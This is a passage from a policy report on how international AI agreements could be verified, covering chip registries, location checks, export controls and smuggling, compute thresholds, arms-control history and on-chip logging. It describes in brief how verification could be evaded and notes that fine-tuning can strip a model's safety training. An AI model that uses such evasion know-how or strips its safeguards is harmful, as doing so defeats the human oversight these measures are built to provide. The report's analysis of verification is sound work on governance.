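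A complete count therefore shows how much computing a country could do, but not what it has computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats verifying what declared chips compute and ruling out hidden collections of chips as separate tasks. A count does not accomplish either task.

Lost chips are also hard to find. They emit no radiation, so port detectors cannot pick them out as they can nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that AI chips also look much like other computers from a distance. Only large groups of chips are conspicuous, because of the electricity they use and the heat they release. For example, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking each chip from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search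 for secret data centres.

### A registry from factory to data centre

In a chip registry, each AI chip would have a unique identity from the day it was made. The factory would report the chip, and later entries would record its testing, packaging, sale and installation. Owners would report any move, resale or destruction. Inspectors would visit declared data centres and compare a random sample of chips with the registry. If chips could disappear between visits, the data centres would also need cameras and guarded exits.

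A chip's identity has to be hard to copy. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) mentions a possible technique that uses tiny accidental differences between chips as a fingerprint, but says it needs more research. Ansari rates registries as "near-term", meaning they require engineering work but no fundamental research. Analysts can already use customs data to look for suspicious trade routes.

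New AI chips would be easier to count than those already in use. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each one at its source. Millions of older chips are already in use, and a registry would depend on their owners to declare them. The IAEA faces a similar problem when a country with an existing nuclear industry accepts safeguards, since inspectors have to establish how much material the country produced before they arrived. North Korea's first declaration of its material proved false.

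Krawec's study gives an idea of which parts of this could happen soon. Krawec took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for a counterpart to each in AI development and compute. She considered how complex each would be, whether it required cooperation between states, who would be willing to run it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three of them at length:

| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Feasibility | Reason |
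|---|---|---|---|
| Database of published information | Public database of model releases, company disclosures, patents and chip shipments | High | Independent researchers could build it without the consent of states or companies |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as compute use and outside audits | Medium | Companies already publish some reports but would have to agree to publish more |
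| Itemised list of nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of all chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low | It needs a central body with the power to demand the list |

Epoch AI's catalogues already do part of what Krawec wants from a public database. The low rating for hardware lists is more surprising, because Scher and Thiergart rate a very similar registry as highly feasible and think it could be ready in under a year. But they assume the major governments are strongly committed to cooperation, while Krawec considers what could be done without that commitment. Both ratings can be right, because the paperwork is easy but it is hard to make companies and governments submit it.

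### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A registry would be more reliable if chips could confirm their location. In the method Ansari describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server in less than 30 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip appear further away than it is, but not closer.

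Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than a million dollars over several years. The method reveals only a chip's approximate location, so owners may find it more acceptable than an inspection.

The check locates the key, not the chip. A state that extracted the key could smuggle the chip out and leave a cheap device in Singapore that uses the key to respond to the check. Nvidia's H100 has a suitable key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined government. In November 2024 they wrote that secure versions were at least two years away. They suggest enclosing existing chips in tamper-proof cases with a separate security processor, which would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Installing the cases requires physical access to the chips, which means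 finding them first.

### Export controls, smuggling and Chinese production

Governments already restrict the spread of AI chips through export controls, which do not require China's agreement. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Haydn Belfield calls these controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), he proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT and argues that stronger export controls would keep that option open.

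Export controls restrict where sellers may send chips, but do not by themselves provide a way to check where the chips went. In an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026, American prosecutors accused a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China on behalf of a company called Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The scheme allegedly used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

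If the allegation is true, the inspectors' count could have been correct even though the chips were gone. Nuclear inspectors can measure the radiation from a fuel assembly to see whether it is a dummy. To expose a replica server, an inspector would have to switch it on and verify each chip's identity using that chip's key.

Congress is considering a requirement of this kind. The Chip Security Act, in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, gives the Commerce Department a year to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, or location signals as options for the mechanism. Nvidia's trade association had called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster,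 a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it.

The choice between these options matters because a company's statement would add little against a smuggler who owns the company. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that even the inspections need only be "periodic". Rehman argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be, so that nobody has time to prepare.

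On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the House bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other acts restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days.

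Chinese factories are outside this system. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, cites an American official's estimate in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. For 2026, Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C. That is about 3 per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, and CEPA still sees a material gap between Huawei's systems and Nvidia's newest. But if each chip did as much work as an H100, 600,000 of them could together perform 10²⁷ operations in about 48 days, the most computation that even the loosest treaty proposals would allow in one training run.

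A registry based only on TSMC's output would miss these chips, so an agreement with China would need inspectors in Chinese factories too. Export controls may make this problem worse. Sastry and colleagues note that these controls encourage a supply chain without American inputs. The more chips that chain produces, the less complete a count at today's few suppliers would be.

### Compute thresholds as the counterpart of the significant quantity

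The IAEA needs a figure for how much missing plutonium matters, and an AI inspectorate would need a similar figure for compute. Proposed agreements generally set it as a number of operations in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that do so. Aaron Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues those above 10²⁵, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre would both set the limit at 10²⁷.

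Inspectors need these numbers converted into chips and days. At 40 per cent of its maximum speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ten thousand of them therefore do 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10²⁵.

| Size of training run | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 1 million H100s | H100s needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.9 days | 42 minutes | 1,000 |
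| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 7 hours | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 289 days | 2.9 days | 100,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 7.9 years | 29 days | 1,000,000 |

About a million chips might remain unaccounted for. If they were as powerful as H100s and their owners could bring them together, they could complete one run of 10²⁷ operations, or a hundred runs of 10²⁵, each month.

The strictest and loosest proposed limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. Critics of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium would lower it from 8 kilograms to perhaps 3, a factor of less than three. The nuclear figures are close together because physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much compute makes a model dangerous. The proposed compute limits reflect different policies. A ban at 10²⁴ would rule out runs a hundred times smaller than those the leading companies have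 already carried out, while a limit of 10²⁷ would allow them somewhat larger runs.

The IAEA also considers how quickly a state could turn material into a bomb. Limits on processing speed would similarly restrict how quickly a developer could accumulate computation. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit systems faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second, and Aguirre those faster than 10²⁰. If these figures refer to the chips' maximum speed, they correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a developer who broke the rules using the largest permitted system would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations under the lower limit and nine and a half months under the higher one. Inspectors would have that long to detect the violation, provided the developer could not combine several systems.

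Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which leaves a wide safety margin. But such a low threshold makes counting much more laborious. To have a 90 per cent chance of noticing 16 chips missing from a data centre with 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 13,400 of them.

Existing laws use thresholds more modestly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs and computing clusters, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari notes that these rules relied on the companies' own figures, with no independent technical check.

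### How a fixed threshold erodes

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as they are now, but the significance of a fixed number of operations will change, because developers keep getting more from each operation and chipmakers keep increasing the number of operations per watt.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips improve by about 1.6 times in computing per watt each year. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. In just over two years, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁴, so even the strictest of the four limits would no longer cover it. The power needed to train it in a month would fall by a factor of 4.8 each year. Training that now requires ten thousand H100s drawing 10 megawatts would need about 90 kilowatts after three years, roughly what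 a data centre in a 12-metre shipping container uses now.

The threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same ability. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to make enforcement harder, because more people could afford a violation and the sites would be smaller. They think the search for hidden sites would fail first, while tracking new chips would still work because a registry follows each chip individually.

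Regulators, by contrast, face pressure to raise their compute thresholds. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows a hundredfold in a little over three years, so a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones. One group of researchers therefore recommends raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. That makes sense if the purpose is to focus on the most advanced models of the day, but a treaty meant to prevent anyone from gaining a particular dangerous ability would need to lower its limit over the same years.

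Developers can also stay below a threshold without giving up much capability. Ansari lists four ways to do this, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, which takes far less compute than training a new one, or use a large model to teach a smaller one. It can also train a small model below the limit and enlarge it afterwards, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which improves the results without adding to the training total. An agreement could close some of these gaps by adding up all the compute behind a model, including that of the models it learned from. Inspectors would then need a record of the earlier models behind each model as well as an inventory of chips.

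## What can be forbidden when a technology has many lawful uses

Governments have to agree on what a rule forbids before they can enforce it with chip registries and compute limits. Agreement is difficult when nearly everyone who uses the technology uses it lawfully. Nuclear negotiators faced a milder form of this problem, because few businesses need to enrich uranium. Almost every business uses computing, and the same data centre can train models for hospitals or for an army.

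### When dual use prevents agreement

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited missiles but not cyber weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether military and civilian equipment differ in appearance, development, and place of deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. If distinguishability is low, states need more information to detect a violation, which often means sending inspectors.

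Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. An inspector checking one use of such a technology may learn secrets about many others. If a technology is highly integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, states need intrusive inspections but are unwilling to accept them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

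They tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. By their own assessment, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The most persuasive cases are those where a technology changed while the negotiating parties stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so Washington asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

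In space, by contrast, weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful technology. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit had no provisions for verification, because American officials were confident that they could identify an armed satellite. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and companies had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In the first, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

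| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | Integration | Result or prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Yes | Low | Limits verified by satellite, later also by inspection |
| Uranium enrichment plants | No | Low | Intrusive inspections that states can accept |
| Chemical production | No | Low in armed forces, high in industry | Intrusive inspections, with limits to protect trade secrets |
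| Biological production since 1953 | No | Low in armed forces, high in industry | A ban without verification |
| AI data centres | No | Increasingly high in both | No agreement on limiting military AI |

Because enrichment has low integration, inspectors can get the close access they need to enrichment plants without learning much about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they were worried only about nuclear technology. They also recognised that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

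Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological production the same scores on both variables, yet only chemical production has an inspection system. They place chemical technology outside the dead zone because armed forces have little use for chemical weapons, but they score biological weapons the same way, so something else must explain the difference. Daley, who uses their theory, notes that talks on verifying the biological ban failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. The chemical case is more encouraging for AI because it shows that states can accept inspections in an industry that supplies much of the economy.

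Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to meet "insurmountable challenges". They argue that any sign of a system's military purpose would be buried in its code, and that states would refuse to disclose the code because doing so could expose other forces and products. This forecast goes beyond their data, which excluded components such as microprocessors and enabling technologies such as electricity. They acknowledge that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies.

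Their theory also concerns the line between military and civilian use, whereas a limit on large training runs would apply to both. Inspectors would have to determine a run's size but not its purpose. Daley places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. They are big installations with visible power and cooling supplies, but one cluster may serve researchers, paying customers and intelligence agencies. A rule based on scale makes violations easier to define, but inspectors could still learn secrets unrelated to the rule.

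### From international ownership to inspection

In early 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson of the US State Department asked a board of consultants how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal led the board, whose members included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The board's report, which became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed dividing nuclear activities into safe and dangerous ones.

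The consultants considered an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning that material into a weapon. An activity was safe only if it was physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, whatever its operators intended. Only an international authority would be allowed to mine uranium, enrich it, make plutonium or do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest, including medical work with radioactive tracers, research with small reactors and, under some supervision, running certain power stations.

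International ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only an international authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whereas if any country may mine it for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out what happens to the ore from every mine. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the inspection of national mines as "a most difficult thing".

The power stations would run on "denatured" fuel, which contains an added material so that it works in a reactor but does not readily make an explosive. Removing that material would require complex installations, and the consultants estimated that a government that seized one reactor's fuel might need two or three years to make a few bombs. Some readers misunderstood how much safety this offered, and the State Department (1946) released a clarification in April. The consultants had warned that the line between safe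 and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed". They thought an authority would deserve confidence only if it could keep re-examining that line.

The closest thing AI has to denatured fuel is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. It is a poor equivalent, because anyone who has the model's weights can undo the training with a little fine-tuning, while a government that wanted to purify denatured fuel would have to build a plant.

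President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch added two provisions on matters the consultants had deliberately left open. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, he proposed specific penalties for offences such as illegally owning a bomb, and wanted to stop countries from using their UN veto to escape them. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, refused to give up its veto and proposed instead to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months of ratification.

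The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan 10-0 on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* gives this as the reason the plan was not adopted. The Department of Energy considers the plan to have been dead by early 1947. The United States went on expanding its arsenal, and the Soviet Union continued its crash programme to build a bomb.

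Governments eventually settled on inspection, which the consultants had thought inadequate, according to a history from Y-12, the American nuclear plant at Oak Ridge. The NPT forbids countries without nuclear weapons to build a bomb, but lets them run the enrichment and reprocessing plants that can make its material, as long as the plants are inspected. The State Department understood the risk, concluding in a 1968 document quoted by Vaynman and Volpe that countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be closest to a bomb.

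### Five possible rules for AI

Proposals for AI differ in what they would forbid, and therefore in what other countries would have to observe.

| Rule | What it forbids | What others must observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | New training runs above a set size | Where chips are and what they are doing | Models already trained, and gains made at inference |
| Advance notice | Large training runs that nobody has declared | Records of chip use, checked against inventories | Any danger from a declared run, and runs split into small parts |
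| Tests before deployment | Release of a model that has not passed | The model's abilities, and whether the released version is the tested one | Secret use by the developer or a government, and theft |
| Ban on a particular use | For example, letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | Software and procedures inside military command | All other uses |
| Control of supply | Sales of chips, tools or services to certain countries | Shipments, resales and cloud customers | Smuggling, foreign production and the supplier's own AI programme |

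The most detailed proposal for a cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation. They want to prevent the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they think may take decades. Their draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ require approval and monitoring, and smaller ones require neither. The United States and China would lead the governing council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

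Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, but developers could not train many of them again. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took four times as much computation as the cap allows.

A cap on computation would not stay sufficient for decades, because the compute needed for a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take only 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 can perform in about 12 hours. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

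They would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could monitor such research through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized runs use only approved methods, because a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

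The 1946 consultants also wanted to place some research under international control, but research on atomic explosives has few other purposes. AI research is much harder to separate by purpose, because a method that lets a medical model learn from less data might do the same for a general one. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and argue only that a long halt would fail without such restrictions.

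The draft also leaves existing chips in use, so a government that left the treaty could break out faster because it would already have the machines it needed. If the parties dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but until then everyone would lose the benefits of existing models. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time and rely on strong verification and enforcement.

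Daley's example is much less demanding. It requires developers to declare large training runs in advance but sets no upper limit, because its purpose is to give warning. If inspectors discover a run only after the developer has finished the model and copied the weights, the warning comes too late to prevent anything. A developer could also split a run among several companies or countries to keep each piece below the threshold, so the parties would need rules for counting the pieces together.

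Tests before deployment would work more like the approval of medicines. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, name the US Food and Drug Administration as one model for governing AI. Tests measure what an AI system can do, which compute indicates only roughly. But the system's weights exist before testers receive it, so the developer may already be using it internally or thieves may have copied it. Scher and colleagues want to stop development earlier because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. A government can also use a military system without releasing it, so a rule about release would miss the systems that rival states fear most.

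States can ban particular uses of a technology without restricting the technology itself. Vaynman and Volpe recommend such rules for technologies in the dead zone, because states can observe what others do more easily than what they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, restricted the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. But a state can respond to a violation only after the harm has occurred.

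A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would be even harder to verify. A chemical attack leaves victims as evidence, but a missile launch does not show whether a person or a machine decided on it. No nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its launch software. The rule would also need careful wording, because AI can have legitimate uses in nuclear command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI brings both opportunities and risks to nuclear command. The experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists likewise saw areas where AI could help, as well as considerable room for policies to reduce the risks.

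Some governments may want to automate nuclear retaliation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how automation could make nuclear threats more effective. If no human can call off a retaliatory strike, an enemy has less reason to think the threat is a bluff. A promise to keep humans in charge may still be worth having, since every government has its own reasons to avoid an accidental launch, but other countries would mostly have to trust that it was being kept.

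Supply controls do not require the other side's consent. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, want the United States and its allies to withhold chips, chipmaking tools, software, cloud services and expertise from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They admit that people evade today's controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's advantages in supply will last another five to ten years. Supply controls also do not restrain the countries that impose them, so they cannot reassure a rival.

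### What happens after training

A rule about training does not cover inference. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, generate long sequences of intermediate steps before they answer. Daley notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run.

Ten thousand H100s could use up an allowance of 10²⁴ operations in less than three days of training. If they spent the following year running the model at the same speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than a hundred times the allowance. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would check that the chips were doing inference, but the main limit applies to training.

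Scher and colleagues say that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already exists, states will also have to control inference, which requires more invasive measures. A ban on new training runs would not restrict the use of models that are already trained. There are signs that controls on inference may become necessary. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

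Published weights are even harder to control. If someone broke a ban on publishing them, other countries could easily detect it, because anyone can see what is available for download, but they could not reverse the release. After DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Tencent and Huawei offered the model within days or weeks. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Gibbons quotes, Panda and LaRoche write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful, general tool that its users can improve.

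Horowitz and Kahn also conclude that if published models are almost as good as the best ones, they may be enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. States would then have less reason to accumulate chips, and rules for a few leading companies would prevent fewer dangerous uses. This objection is strong if the main danger comes from abilities that many models already have, but weaker if it comes from future models that only a few companies could train.

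Secret copying is harder to detect than publication. A thief who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A company can also train its own model on the answers of another company's model. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly did this with Western models, although the models' owners prohibited it. This method requires no theft of weights, and the requests can look like those of an ordinary customer.

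Private ownership makes all these rules harder to apply. American law made fissile material government property in 1946, but today private companies own many of the most advanced models and the data centres that run them. Putting these centres under international ownership, as the 1946 consultants proposed for uranium mines and enrichment plants, would mean taking over some of the world's most valuable businesses. Horowitz and Kahn point out that companies also have a commercial reason to make their models widely available.

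Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases, one person can make a decision that might harm millions of people. But unlike the direct damage from a nuclear launch, the harm from an AI model depends on what its users do with it, so a treaty would have to regulate companies and their customers through national law. This lends some support to LaRoche and Panda's advice to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks.

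### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg consider AI arms control a category error. In their view, arms control is designed for counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general capability, and countries compete over it by building up their industries. The same model can do legal work, prepare an online fraud and help design proteins in a single day, without any change an inspector could see in an inventory. They say computing time, model weights, engineering talent and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.

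Their other objections are political. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. China is behind in several important areas, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They see China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write the rules and speed the spread of technology to China and its allies. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance as precedents.

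Dodge and Hochberg also blame "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained staff that countries received under such arrangements ended up in weapons programmes. They expect cooperation on AI to spread dangerous capabilities in the same way, and conclude that the United States should move as fast as possible while denying supplies to its adversaries.

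Dodge and Hochberg's technical argument that an inventory of chips is impossible conflicts with their recommendation to keep chips from China. To do that, the United States would have to know where the chips are and who rents time on them. They even want the controls to cover chips that buyers already have, and a government that could enforce such controls would have much of that inventory. Their political argument is stronger, but the German case was a failure of enforcement, not detection, because other governments knew about the violations and did not act.

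Horowitz and Kahn object to the nuclear comparison without assuming that China would cheat. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI will mostly have commercial uses and non-weapon military uses. Acquiring even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI increases gradually as it improves. Horowitz and Kahn would rather strengthen the bodies that already set standards for fields such as aviation, telecommunications and medicines.

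They allow one exception, superintelligence, which might give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. That would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Scher and colleagues take the possibility seriously enough to design a treaty around it, though their greatest fear is that humans would lose control of such a system. This is the main disagreement between the two groups, and it affects what governments should forbid. Standards for each industry can develop along with AI if it becomes more dangerous only gradually, but if one step could be irreversible, governments need a limit that stops developers before they reach it.

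Other critics reject only part of the comparison. Gibbons thinks it is useful for showing the danger of giving one person so much responsibility, but she criticises the Manhattan Project as a model for AI policy. She wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Panda and McKeon call the analogy "troubled" but think it still offers useful guidance in some areas, including verification.

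### Covering only large-scale compute

Supporters of compute limits reply that a treaty does not have to cover all of AI. The 1946 consultants did not try to control all of nuclear science, and left tracers and small reactors open to anyone. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts small training runs and makes explicit exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Daley argues for monitoring large training runs in the near term because they need many chips, a lot of power and close coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished.

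Monitoring the size of training runs is a good answer to the objection that AI has too many uses to control, because an inspector who measures a run does not need to decide whether a protein design is peaceful or a legal brief is honest. But it does not solve the problem of inference, the use of models after they are trained, and large clusters would still contain commercial and military secrets.

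The rules might also extend beyond the largest developers. Scher and colleagues begin with frontier training, but their draft also restricts researchers and requires monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, which many universities and medium-sized companies can afford. Scher and colleagues include such small groups of chips because they want the treaty to work for decades, and algorithms may continue to improve during that time. An agreement that only had to provide warning for a few years could exempt these small groups.

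## Checking what declared data centres compute

A limit on the size of training runs works only if inspectors can find out what the chips in a data centre have computed. Counting the chips does not show this, so inspectors need evidence of the computing itself. By late 2026 researchers had proposed several ways to get this evidence and had begun to measure how well some of them work.

### Four claims and six layers

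In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, owners would confidentially declare their large groups of chips and what they ran on them. Inspectors would then check four claims, which the scheme adapts from a framework that the IAEA uses:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work complied with the rules. For example, a new model passed a required safety test before its release.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
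- No large undeclared groups of chips exist.

If all four claims are true, nobody has committed a large violation. A cheat has to get past only one of the checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest of them. Small violations can also add up if an operator hides some work at a declared site and some at a secret one.

Baker and colleagues identify six "layers" of verification. Each is a set of similar methods that could in principle check all four claims without the other layers. Three depend on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence), and the other three are technical.

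| Technical layer | How it would work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip runs only approved system software, which records what the chip does | Designs that withstand a determined government, and chipmakers willing to adopt them |
| Taps on the network | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Suitable devices, and a way to confirm from the data that nothing else ran |
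| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted computers re-run some of the declared work, and sensors help show whether it accounts for all the computing | Sensors, tamper-proof cases, trusted computers, and tests that expose faked work |

States would need little preparation to start using the layers that depend on people. The technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. Baker and colleagues are hopeful because they could outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they found. But they wrote in July 2025, when engineers had yet to build many of these devices or test them against attack.

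Their scheme covers work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40 per cent of their maximum speed perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The scheme is therefore better suited to treaties with limits at or above 10²⁵ operations than to the draft by Scher and colleagues, which prohibits training runs above 10²⁴.

### Records kept by the chip, and re-running the work

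Training leaves no physical residue, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes creating an artificial one. The chip's built-in software would occasionally save a hash of the model weights in its memory. A hash is a short number computed from data. Changing any part of the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights.

The developer would keep a fuller record of each training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at successive stages. Inspectors would choose chips at random and read their logs. For each fingerprint they found, the developer would have to produce the record of the run it came from. The two sides would then repeat parts of that run from a saved copy of the weights and check that the resulting weights match the logged fingerprint. If the developer has no matching record, the chip was used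 in an undeclared run.

By repeating the declared work, inspectors could check its size and also test whether the training data contained, say, code for cyberattacks, or how well the finished model performs on a dangerous task. The same procedure could therefore support several different treaties. Under a version in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, operators would declare what their chips do, and the treaty's technical body would coordinate re-running the declared work. The draft also provides for continuous on-site monitoring of chip use.

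Shavit described the proposal as a high-level design with unsolved problems. By 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many could not keep such logs securely, and governments might not be able to find them. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have since built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test models confidentially. However, Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

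Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult, because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. An honest re-run can therefore differ slightly from the original. Inspectors have to allow for small differences without letting a cheat hide large ones. They also need ways to recognise code and data designed to pass a partial re-run, a problem that Baker and colleagues list as open.

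### How much a random sample can miss

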